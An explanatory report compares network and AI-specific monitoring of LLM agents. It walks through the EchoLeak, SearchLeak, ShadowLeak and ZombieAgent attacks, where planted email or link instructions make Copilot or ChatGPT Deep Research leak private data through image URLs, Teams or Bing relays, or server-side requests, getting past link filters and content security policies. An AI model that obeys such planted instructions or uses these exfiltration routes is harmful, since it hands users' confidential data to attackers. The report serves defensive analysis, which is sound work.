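# Network-level and AI-specific security monitoring of LLM agents: which threats each can detect

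## What network tools and AI-specific tools can observe

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model receives a request, outputs an action such as opening a file, and uses the result to generate the next action until the task is finished. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle email. An agent that can read private documents and send messages gives attackers a new way into an organisation, so security teams need to be able to notice when one goes wrong.

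Network-level monitoring looks for threats in the traffic between machines, using firewalls, logs of domain name lookups, intrusion detection systems and proxies. AI-specific monitoring examines the model's prompts, the documents it retrieves, its outputs, the tools it calls, or its behaviour under test. Host telemetry, a third source, records processes, files and connections on the machine where the agent runs. Which of these can detect a given threat depends on what evidence the threat leaves and where.

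### The records of one task

Suppose an employee asks an assistant on her laptop to answer a supplier who wants a delivery date. The agent application, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model her request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments. This first call is to read the supplier's email. The application runs the tool and sends the email's text back to the model. The model then returns a call to fetch the delivery schedule and, after receiving the schedule, a call to send a reply. In the last exchange, it returns a message telling the employee that the reply was sent.

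That makes three tool calls and four exchanges with the model. In many designs, each exchange carries the whole conversation so far, so the uploads grow as the task proceeds. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a run like this into eight stages. These include an early step in which the application asks a server which tools exist, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call external tools.

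The task leaves records in four places.

| Place | What the email task leaves there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's network | Lookups of the model provider's and mail service's domain names; the time, addresses and size of each connection | The text of the email, file and reply, unless a proxy decrypts it; the program behind each connection |
| The host (the laptop) | The agent's process and any programs it starts; the files it opens; its connections, with the user account | The reason the agent opened a file; the text inside encrypted connections |
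| The agent application | The request, the standing instructions, each tool call with its arguments and result, the final answer | Whatever the developer chose not to log |
| The model provider | Every prompt, including the email and file text inside it; every model output; the customer's account | What the application did with the model's tool calls |

If the delivery schedule is stored on the laptop's disk, opening it creates no network record, but the next prompt sends its text over the network.

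The records an agent leaves on its host computer vary considerably with its design. Canale and Soulis (2026) compared two agents in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left traces in all six layers of evidence examined, including its installation, configuration and history. A short home-made Python agent left only two traces, a connection to the model provider and a command shell it had started. An email agent may not even start a shell, because its tools can run inside its own process. Standard logging tools such as Microsoft's Sysmon can still record each process's domain lookups and connections, and recording in the operating system's kernel can link such actions to the prompts behind them.

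The application has the most complete record of what an agent did, if logging is turned on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a common format for these records (a span is a timed record of one operation), with fields for the system instructions, the text of retrieval queries and the arguments of each tool call. Its sample log shows a question about the weather in Paris, the call to a weather tool and the tool's answer, in order. With the same kind of log for the supplier's email, an investigator could read exactly what the agent received and sent.

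### The same task under attack

Now suppose the supplier's email also contains an instruction for the assistant to attach the company's confidential price list. If the agent does so, this is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, warns that such instructions can arrive through phishing emails and web search results. The attack works because the application combines the user's instructions and the outsider's text into one stream of input, and the model has no reliable way to determine which has authority.

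Sending out the price list is exfiltration, which means moving data to someone not entitled to it. An agent can do this with an attachment or, if it can fetch web pages, by putting the data in the address of a page it requests.

Model poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the model's training data or its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it misbehaves, often only when a trigger appears. A poisoned model might handle the employee's mail correctly for months but send an outsider a copy of any message that names a particular project.

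Prompt injection appears as text, while exfiltration appears as a tool call and usually as network traffic. Poisoning changes the model's weights and may produce no visible event for a long time.

### How network tools work

The simplest network evidence is the flow record, which summarizes one connection by listing the two addresses and ports, the start time, the duration, and the bytes and packets sent in each direction. A router or firewall can produce millions of these records with little overhead. For the email task, they would show a series of exchanges between the laptop and the model provider and some traffic to the mail service. An analyst can search them for an unfamiliar destination or an unusually large upload.

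Before a program connects to a service, it normally asks a DNS server to translate the service's domain name into an address, and DNS logs record the name requested. Security products match these names, or the web addresses in proxy logs, against catalogues of known services. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications. Microsoft's product cannot discover applications that are missing from the catalogue.

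A signature-based intrusion detection system compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, such as a byte sequence in an exploit or the domain of a known criminal server. It is precise when the pattern is stable, but prompt injection rarely has a stable pattern because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways. If the traffic is encrypted, the system cannot read the instruction and can match only addresses, domain names and the connection's opening messages.

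Anomaly detection tools learn how often a machine connects, to where and with how much data, then flag departures from that baseline. TechRadar's *Why self-running agents are creating the biggest security crisis of 2026*, an opinion piece by a manager at the network security vendor ExtraHop, gives the example of an agent that normally queries a database to write reports but suddenly tries to transfer a file to an external address. The method suits this agent because its job is narrow. A general assistant that visits new websites every day has a much looser baseline, so a new destination is weaker evidence of a problem.

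Data loss prevention (DLP) examines outgoing content for material that should stay inside the organisation, such as card numbers, passwords or documents with a confidential label. It has to read the content, so on the network it usually depends on inspecting TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. For TLS inspection, the organisation installs its own certificate authority on its computers so that they trust a proxy it controls. Each computer makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which makes another to the real server and can read the content passing between them. This covers only traffic that passes through the proxy from machines the organisation manages, and some applications reject the proxy's certificate.

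*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared several such controls in a small experiment at eBay. The researchers planted instructions in a web page and asked an agent to summarise it, with 30 runs for each defence. With no defence, the agent sent a secret to the attacker's server in every run. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 67% of runs, and marking the web text as untrusted had no effect. An allowlist, which permits requests only to named domains, blocked every attempt. Nothing leaked under two DLP-style checks either, but the agent attempted far fewer leaks in those runs (none under one of the checks), so the results are weak evidence of what the checks would have caught. The allowlist result is stronger evidence, but only for an easy case, because the attacker's domain was plainly outside the list.

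### What encryption hides

TLS hides the content of a connection and, in its current version, most of the opening handshake. The server name remains readable. The client sends it in its first message so that a machine hosting many sites can select the right one. Anyone on the path can therefore see that a laptop is contacting a particular model provider.

A newer standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), removes that clue. The client prepares two opening messages. It encrypts the inner one, which holds the true server name, with a public key that the hosting provider has published, then wraps it in an outer one that carries harmless values. The provider's server decrypts the inner message and uses it to continue the connection. An observer learns which hosting provider the client is using but not which of its sites.

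An unencrypted DNS query or a distinctive server address can still reveal the destination, as Rescorla and colleagues point out. For example, Anthropic documents address ranges for its API, so a connection to one of them is identifiable without a domain name. A service that shares its addresses with thousands of other sites is much harder to identify.

Network tools can see traffic metadata (addresses, packet sizes, directions and timing) whether or not the names are visible. A model that streams its answer word by word produces a recognisable timing pattern. Researchers have used such patterns to identify which agent was running, with an F1 score (explained below) of 0.866 in one study. Detecting whether someone has hijacked the agent is a different problem.

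Besides encryption, Canale and Soulis list other limits on monitoring that apply even to readable traffic. An approved application and an unapproved script look the same on the network if they call the same provider. Laptops are often used outside the office, where office sensors can't monitor them. A model running on the laptop generates no external traffic, and an agent running entirely in a provider's cloud leaves no trace on the laptop.

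### Tools that read prompts, tool calls and models

Prompt inspection checks the text that enters or leaves a model, usually with a classifier or a second language model. It can run before the text reaches the model, and block it, or afterwards on logs. Bali (2026), writing for the security vendor Darktrace in *Prompt Security in Enterprise AI*, says inspection should determine what the user wanted, whether the prompt contained confidential data or broke company policy, and whether it was unusual for that agent. Bali also acknowledges the main weakness, which is that an ordinary, low-risk prompt can still lead an agent to a high-risk action that can't be detected from the prompt alone.

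Classifiers also miss injections in unfamiliar kinds of text. *LogJack* (2026) tested agents that read cloud error logs to diagnose faults. Outsiders can influence these logs because applications often copy user input into error messages. The study tested guardrails from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source classifier, and found that the log format defeated all input-side detection.

Tool-call monitoring checks the names, arguments and results of the tools an agent uses. In the supplier example, it could compare the recipient of the reply with the sender of the original email, or flag a price list attached to a message about delivery dates. Some checks need no language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging a request for far more than $1,000 when a payment tool normally handles sums below that, and a tool result in which a true-or-false field contains a sentence of instructions.

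An organisation that holds a model's weights can also examine the model itself. It can compare the file's cryptographic hash with that of the approved version to check whether anyone has altered it since approval, though a match does not rule out poisoning before approval. It can measure how much an update changed the weights and look for abrupt or unusually concentrated shifts. It can also run the model on prepared prompts, or examine its internal activity, to look for behaviour that has not appeared in normal use. A customer who reaches a closed model through an API can do little beyond sending test prompts.

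These descriptions mix two separate properties, what a tool reads and where it sits. ExtraHop sells a product that does AI-specific inspection from the network, decrypting AI traffic and analysing prompts, responses and the use of MCP tools. The detector that Canale and Soulis built runs on the laptop but never reads a prompt. It relies heavily on evidence a network team would use, such as connections and domain names, and links it to the process and the user. When a vendor describes a product as "network-based", a buyer still has to ask whether it reads content or only metadata.

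### Three conditions for detection

A monitor can catch a threat only if all of the following hold:

- evidence of the threat passes the monitor's sensor;
- the monitor can read that evidence;
- the evidence differs from legitimate activity.

In the main experiment in *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues ran their web-page attack 480 times in different forms, and the agent leaked data in 423 runs (88%). In 95% of those runs, the agent's final answer to the user was harmless and the secret left only through a web request. A safety check on the final answer would have missed these leaks, however good its classifier was. The setting favoured the attacker (a small open model, few instructions, the secret placed directly in view), so the 88% success rate doesn't indicate how often the attack would work on commercial products. The finding that most leaks were visible only in web requests depends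 less on those choices.

On the network, whether a monitoring tool can read the data depends mostly on encryption. Application logs can also lack the necessary detail. A log that records the name of each tool the agent calls, but not the arguments, would show that the agent sent an email but not that it attached the price list.

The hardest requirement to meet is that evidence differ from normal activity, and better access does not always help. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with "behavioural twins", an agent and an ordinary script that start the same shell and make the same pattern of connections, except that the agent connects to a model provider and the script to an unrelated service. A detector that uses only features the twins share must either flag both programs or miss the agent. In their test, two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every harmless twin. Their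 own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged none and found every agent in most runs. The test used synthetic agents on a single workstation, and Canale and Soulis accept that finer features such as timing might separate real agents from real scripts. But the same logic applies to hijacked agents. If an agent's job is to email files to suppliers, emailing the wrong file to a supplier may look normal.

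Audit logs have the same problem. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then alters contracts and approves payments. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose researchers test a detector on 1,000 agent tasks, of which 100 are attacks. It flags 80 of the attacks and 90 of the 900 harmless tasks.

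Recall is the share of attacks a detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. If attacks become rarer, precision falls even though recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

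F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 score is about 0.59. A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, so a detector can't get one by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall but poor precision.

Many detectors produce a score and leave the user to choose the threshold for an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless task, with ties counting half. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless tasks score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates a busy security team needs.

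A false positive rate also depends on what the study counts as a false positive. Lan and colleagues report a rate of zero because the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages. A true rate of up to about 2.5% would still be consistent with that result. More importantly, the experimenters knew which server belonged to the attacker. A company watching its own traffic sees requests to many unfamiliar servers and has to work out which of them matter.

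### Decrypted traffic or records from the application

Vendors of network detection argue that the network is the best place to watch agents. ExtraHop calls it a source of truth and says that decrypted traffic reveals prompt injection, suspicious data flows and risky agent actions, without intrusive controls inside the application. The TechRadar piece adds that individually normal steps may together amount to a breach, which an observer of the whole network is well placed to notice. ExtraHop sells the product it recommends, and neither text gives a detection rate. But Lan and colleagues, who work for an online marketplace, independently support part of the argument by also calling for outbound traffic to be treated as a primary measure of agent security. A network sensor also keeps recording when an application's own logs are incomplete.

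Zhang and colleagues start from the application. They argue that no amount of testing or filtering will make such systems immune, so operators should expect failures and keep records from every stage of the workflow. Their paper covers fourteen categories of threat and names the records to keep for each. The ones closest to the threats discussed here are these:

| Attack | Records assigned to it |
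|---|---|
| Instructions in a user's prompt | The raw prompt text, to search for suspicious phrases and false separators |
| Instructions in a retrieved document | Document identifiers, rankings and hashes; source, author and freshness; the retrieved text |
| Instructions in a tool's output | Field types and lengths; signs of commands where data belongs; the output's position in the prompt |
| Poisoning of a deployed model | Changes to the model registry; signatures and checksums; statistics on weight changes; access to the serving machines |
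| Leakage of sensitive data | DLP scan results; raw output beside the redacted version; access decisions for each user and document |
| Misuse of a tool with excessive privileges | Arguments outside the usual range; low-privilege users who trigger high-privilege calls |
| Theft of a deployed model | Query volumes and patterns; large downloads from the registry; spikes in outbound transfers |

The scheme uses some network evidence, treating outbound transfers as a sign of model theft and using gateway logs to detect attempts to overload a system. But for leakage of sensitive data, it concentrates on the model's answers, document permissions, and secrets left in logs and caches. An organisation that kept only those records could miss the leaks in *Silent Egress*, where the answer was harmless but a tool's web request carried the secret out. The check on tool arguments, which the paper lists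 under misuse, would be more relevant to these leaks. The scheme leaves out attacks during training, such as poisoning a model before deployment. The paper only proposes the scheme and does not measure how well any of these records would work.

A network proxy that decrypts a prompt captures much the same text as the application's log. The application also has context that may never cross the network, such as which document a sentence came from and whether the user had permission to see it. Government advice leans towards collecting more of this context. TechInformed reports that the six cyber agencies, in their guidance, tell operators to monitor tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions as well as inputs and outputs. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also asks operators to monitor an agent's tools for misuse, injection and poisoning.

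Even in a detailed record, a legitimate complex instruction can read just like a malicious one, so a strict filter interrupts real work and a lenient one lets attacks through. Interpreting free text often takes another language model, which slows every step, so Zhang and colleagues propose applying lightweight fixed rules first and using a model only for doubtful cases. Closed products are even harder to monitor because the customer may have no access to the text the model actually received. For these products, Zhang and colleagues can only ask cloud providers to open limited monitoring interfaces.

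## EchoLeak: hidden instructions in an email read by Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a closed product that runs on Microsoft's servers and answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee a single email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025), which is based on public material, reports that Microsoft deployed a fix in May.

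The flaw became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, so there are no logs from a real theft to examine.

### How one email could send data out

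The attack that the Aim team built begins with an email that looks like ordinary workplace guidance, and the employee doesn't have to open it (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

Later, the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as the company's leave policy. Copilot searches the company's data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers' email was long and covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it. Once it does, the planted instructions are in the same prompt as the employee's private files and earlier messages.

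The instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in a web address. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the researchers first used a link that would send the data to the attacker when the employee clicked it. They then replaced the link with an image, because a browser requests images automatically when it displays a page, and that request would carry the data without a click.

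Microsoft had two protections against this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter did not catch links written in an alternative format. The Copilot web page also had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams address would fetch any web page named in the request. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, passing on the private data contained in the image's address.

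Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI product to need no action by the victim. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Defenders therefore knew the basic method well before June 2025.

### What each monitor could see

The table shows what five kinds of monitor could detect of the attack. The entries are inferred from where each tool is placed, not from tests.

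| Step | Mail filter | Network monitor without decryption | Network monitor with TLS inspection | Prompt classifier | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the mailbox | The whole email | At most an encrypted connection when Outlook downloads it | The email's text, if Outlook downloads it through the proxy | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Nothing | An encrypted connection to Copilot | The employee's question, but not the retrieved email | The retrieved text, before the model reads it | Nothing |
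| The model puts private data in an image address | Nothing | Encrypted traffic from Copilot | The answer, including the image address | Nothing, because it checks only input | The answer, including the image address |
| The browser requests the image | Nothing | A connection to a Teams domain | The full request, including the attacker's address and the private data | Nothing | Nothing |
| A Microsoft server contacts the attacker | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

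The mail filter could scan the whole email, but the email contained little that would justify blocking it. It was plain text with no malware, and it could come from any sender. The researchers' version repeated the same instructions under a series of unrelated headings. A filter could look for that layout, but this rule would miss attacks that didn't use it.

The request that reached the attacker came from a Microsoft server. Ravia, whose team carried out the attack, describes a server that fetches the page on the browser's behalf. Reddy and Gujral, who did not reproduce the attack, leave open whether the attacker would have seen Microsoft's network address or the victim's.

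The customer's own network would therefore have recorded a lookup of a name ending in teams.microsoft.com and an encrypted connection to it, both of which are routine at a company that uses Teams. Microsoft lists the whole domain among the addresses its customers must be able to reach. The allowlist that stopped every leak in the experiment by Lan and colleagues would have let this one through, because it would have to include Teams. The request would still have left a trace on the customer's side, whereas ShadowLeak, a later attack that sent data straight from an AI provider's servers, would leave none.

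TLS inspection would have exposed much more, but many customers had reason not to use it here. Microsoft strongly advises against decrypting Microsoft 365 traffic, warning that inspection can slow the service and break the connections Copilot depends on, leaving it unresponsive. *SSL decrypt whitelisting recommended vs supported*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, adds that customers who decrypt traffic in Microsoft's "Optimize" or "Allow" categories and then call support should expect to be asked to stop. The Teams domain is in the "Allow" category.

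Security products include settings that apply this advice. Cisco's *Microsoft 365 Compatibility* describes one that exempts both categories from decryption. When it is on, Cisco's logs show only the host or domain, not the full web address that would have contained the stolen data.

Microsoft also argues that decrypting its traffic adds virtually no security, since the data is already under its management. EchoLeak is a counterexample, because a request to a genuine Microsoft service carried private data out. But a company that decrypted the request would still have needed a rule to recognise it. Reddy and Gujral describe the Teams address as a preview service, so requests that name outside websites may be normal there. A DLP rule could catch a card number in the address, but would probably miss the name of a confidential project.

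### Why the classifier missed the email

Microsoft's prompt classifier, XPIA (short for "cross-prompt injection attack"), was better placed than any network tool to detect the planted instructions. It was built solely to find such instructions and could scan them before they reached the model.

Developers train such a classifier on passages that people have labelled as injections or as harmless, so that it gives injections high scores and harmless passages low ones. The application then blocks any new passage that scores above a chosen threshold. Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, the classifier can recognise new wording that resembles its training examples. However, an injection that looks more like the harmless examples gets a low score and passes.

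Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day and ten contain injections. With a threshold low enough to give a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier would block about 1,000 harmless emails a day to catch at most ten malicious ones. The company would probably raise the threshold to avoid this, and then miss the less obvious attacks.

The EchoLeak email was one of these. Its instructions read as if they were for the human recipient, and it never mentioned an AI. Legitimate office email often asks people to collect figures, check files and keep things confidential. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and points to a shortage of good training data from real attacks. The evidence met two of the three conditions for detection, since it passed the sensor and the sensor could read it, but it did not look different enough from legitimate mail.

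More example attacks may help classifiers detect injections. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) says it ran a public contest with more than 800 participants and released over 370,000 of their attack prompts for research. But an attacker can learn from a classifier's decisions. Tests in 2025 and 2026 generally found that filters that did well on fixed collections of known injections did much worse against attackers who could adapt their wording to the filters.

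Ravia suggests checking for a "scope violation" rather than judging the email's tone. The email came from outside the company, yet its instructions referred to private data from inside it, which Ravia considers the main warning sign. A check for this would need to know where each passage in the prompt came from. Copilot has this information, but a classifier that receives only the text does not. Aim sells a guardrail based on this idea, but Ravia gives no detection rate for it. The check would also have to allow for legitimate cases, such as a customer's email asking for a copy of their contract.

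Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. TaskTracker, developed by Microsoft researchers, checks this activity for signs that the model has taken up an injected task. It requires access to the model's internals, so a Copilot customer could not run it.

The output filter missed the attacker's web address in the answer because it did not recognise the link format. Engineers can fix that with an exact rule. Microsoft distinguishes such deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular method fails, from probabilistic ones like classifiers, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that detecting indirect injections deterministically is still an unsolved research problem. EchoLeak shows that deterministic rules still fail when they list the wrong cases. The link filter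 omitted one format, and the content security policy allowed a site that would fetch from any other site.

### What an investigator could find afterwards

The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would not see it among the sources of the answer. The email is harder to hide from Copilot's audit log. According to Microsoft, the log records who used Copilot and when, and which emails and files Copilot accessed. Each listed email or file has a field, XPIADetected, that shows whether the classifier found an injection in it.

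If the log worked this way during an attack like EchoLeak, it would list the attacker's email but show "false" in the field, because the classifier had missed it. An analyst who searched only for flagged items would not find the email. The log also leaves out the conversation, and TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that investigators have to get the full prompts and responses from separate Microsoft tools. The records would help someone reconstruct a theft they already suspected, but would not clearly show that one had happened.

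### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. They also say Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of external messages.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a policy, introduced that year, that keeps external email away from Copilot. It would have stopped EchoLeak at the retrieval step without needing to detect an attack. However, it also prevents Copilot from helping with messages from customers and suppliers, and many employees use email mainly to correspond with them.

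The other control adds injection detection to the mail filter. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a July notice to administrators, says that Defender for Office 365 will treat emails containing injections as high-confidence phishing and quarantine them automatically. An update from Microsoft (2026) moved the worldwide release to early October. Filtering at delivery protects every assistant that later reads the mailbox. But the filter classifies an email before anyone knows which question will retrieve it or which files will accompany it in the prompt, so it has less context than Copilot's own classifier had. The notice gives no detection rate.

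### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak became public, *SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on June 15, 2026, described another way to get data out of Copilot through an image. The attacker sends an employee a genuine link to Copilot's search page, with instructions in the part of the address that normally holds the search terms. One click on the link makes Copilot follow the instructions as if the employee had typed them. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email, which could have contained a login code, and put the email's title in the address of an image.

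Copilot had an output filter that would have made the image harmless by turning it into plain text. However, the filter ran only after the model had finished its answer, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the output filter failed to detect the evidence.

The data left by almost the same route as before. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. The browser contacted Bing, and a Bing server then contacted the attacker. Microsoft rated the vulnerability, CVE-2026-42824, critical, and Varonis reports that Microsoft has fixed it.

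The link itself was the most useful evidence for a customer. It pointed to a trusted Microsoft site, so tools that check only the domain would not flag it. Varonis recommends searching the full addresses of Copilot links for HTML code or instructions to put data in images. A mail filter can check links that arrive by email, and a proxy that decrypts the traffic can check any link.

A customer who followed Microsoft's traffic categories might have been able to decrypt both requests. Microsoft's February 2025 list puts the domains for Copilot's search page and Bing in the "Default" category, which can support inspection, according to the forum thread. But Microsoft's broader guidance specifically names the Copilot domain as known good traffic that customers should not decrypt.

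### Injections on the public web

EchoLeak and SearchLeak were both the work of researchers. To find out what real attackers are doing, Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. Google published the results in April 2026.

A simple text search mostly found research papers and security articles that quoted injections as examples, so Google added two checks. After searching for common phrases, such as "if you are an AI", it used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the surrounding document. People then reviewed the results. A company could not check every page an agent reads this thoroughly.

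Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete the user's files. These were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found few advanced attacks and no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

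The study gives that increase without the counts behind it, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter a malicious page. Common Crawl also omits most social media and contains no private email. More importantly, Google's first stage could find only injections that used familiar phrases. An instruction written as an ordinary request to a human reader, like the EchoLeak email, would probably not have reached the later stages.

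## ShadowLeak: data sent out from the AI provider's own servers

Deep Research is an agent inside ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents, then writes a report that lists its sources. It runs on OpenAI's servers, and users can connect it to accounts such as Gmail. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that a single email could make Deep Research send private data from a user's inbox to an attacker, a flaw they named ShadowLeak. The request that carried the data out came from OpenAI's servers, not from the employee's own browser as in EchoLeak.

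According to Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, its researchers reported the flaw on June 18, 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware (2025) announced it publicly on September 18. OpenAI confirmed the bug report to a news site, and Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in real attacks (The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). As with EchoLeak, there are no logs from a real theft to examine.

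### The path of the data

The attacker's email looked like a routine message about a company restructuring, but it also contained instructions for an AI assistant. An attacker could hide such instructions from human readers with white text or a tiny font. In the demonstration, the user asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee process. The agent read both the attacker's email and a genuine HR message. Following the planted instructions, it took an employee's name and home address from the HR message and opened a URL containing them. The URL was presented as a staff lookup service but belonged to the attacker, so the request delivered the data.

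Early versions of the email failed because the agent refused or searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. Radware says the final version worked in 100% of repeated tests but doesn't say how many there were. A separate advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), says a simpler version worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints the first part of the more elaborate email and gives a success rate of 50%, without saying who ran the tests. The true rate is uncertain, but even 50% would be enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

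The table follows the data from the first email to the finished report.

| Step | Route | Does it cross the customer's network? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email arrives | Attacker → Gmail | Only if the company routes its mail through its own gateway |
| The employee asks for a report | Employee's browser → OpenAI | Yes, encrypted |
| The agent reads the inbox | Gmail → OpenAI | No |
| The agent opens the attacker's page | OpenAI → attacker's server | No |
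| The agent returns its report | OpenAI → employee's browser | Yes, encrypted |

During the theft, the company's network sensors could record only an employee using ChatGPT. The request with the stolen data never passed those sensors, so the first condition for detection was not met. A better firewall would not change that, and TLS inspection would reveal only the employee's question and the finished report. An allowlist could have helped only on OpenAI's servers, where Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

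### Was the attack invisible to the customer?

Radware makes this claim in a narrow and a broad form. Its technical account says that web gateways, endpoint monitoring and browser policies cannot see or intercept the exfiltration, which is correct. Its press release says that the attack "leaves no network level evidence", which is overstated for a company with its own mail gateway, because the attacker's email had to pass through that gateway. Radware also has a commercial interest in the broad version, since its technical account and advisory both invite readers to join the trial of a product for protecting agents.

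A mail gateway could have read the whole email, including the planted instructions and the attacker's web address, and checked for hidden text or a link to a newly registered domain. But marketing emails often contain hidden text too, and the attack did not depend on hiding the instructions. Radware recommends removing hidden text before an agent reads an email, but considers this far less effective against attacks that manipulate a trusted agent. OpenAI says that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such fully developed attacks. It considers detecting them the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

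The gateway would have been more useful once someone knew about the attack, because they could have used it to search for the attacker's domain and find every mailbox that had received the email.

Access logs for the mailbox would have been less useful for detecting the attack. At most, they could show that ChatGPT had read the attacker's email and the HR message, which would look normal because the employee had asked it to read that day's email. An investigator could still use the logs to work out which private messages the agent might have leaked.

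The employee might also have seen an odd entry about an employee's "compliance status" in the agent's report, because the planted instructions told the agent to include a result from the attacker's page. This would have been a weak clue, appearing only after the data had left.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI was in a much better position to detect the leak because its servers processed the attacker's email, ran the agent and made the outgoing request. Its software had the full web address before encrypting the request, so OpenAI did not need to intercept encrypted traffic. However, the agent had encoded the name and home address, so a DLP check would have had to decode the text before searching it for personal data.

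The agent's trace, the ordered record of what it read and did, would have contained even better evidence. It would show the agent reading an outsider's email and a private HR message, then opening a web address from the outsider's email with details from the HR message added to it. It would also show any retries after failed requests.

Radware recommends monitoring the agent's actions and apparent intent to check that they match the user's goal. This can be difficult. In Radware's demonstration, the user asked the agent to check every source that could supply information about a new employee process, and a staff lookup page sounds like one. A monitor would have to detect that the task required reading about employees but not sending their details to an unknown site. Radware gives no detection rate for this approach.

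OpenAI has since described a more exact check in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A separate crawler, which has no access to user data, builds an index of public URLs. Before an agent opens a page automatically, OpenAI checks whether the exact URL is in that index. The URL of a published news article will often be there, but one containing an employee's name and home address almost certainly won't. If the URL isn't in the index, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to approve the request.

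This check does not require deciding whether an email is malicious. It also avoids a problem with lists of trusted sites, where a trusted site may forward a request to another site, as Teams did in EchoLeak. Such a list can also fail without a redirect if it includes the provider's own API, as in the case of Claude's Files API. OpenAI says the protection covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, but gives no recall or false positive rate in either post. False positives are likely to include new pages and pages with addresses generated for one visitor, because a crawler may never have seen them.

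### ZombieAgent

Radware soon found a way around OpenAI's first fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that, after ShadowLeak, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add private data to them. Radware instead supplied many complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

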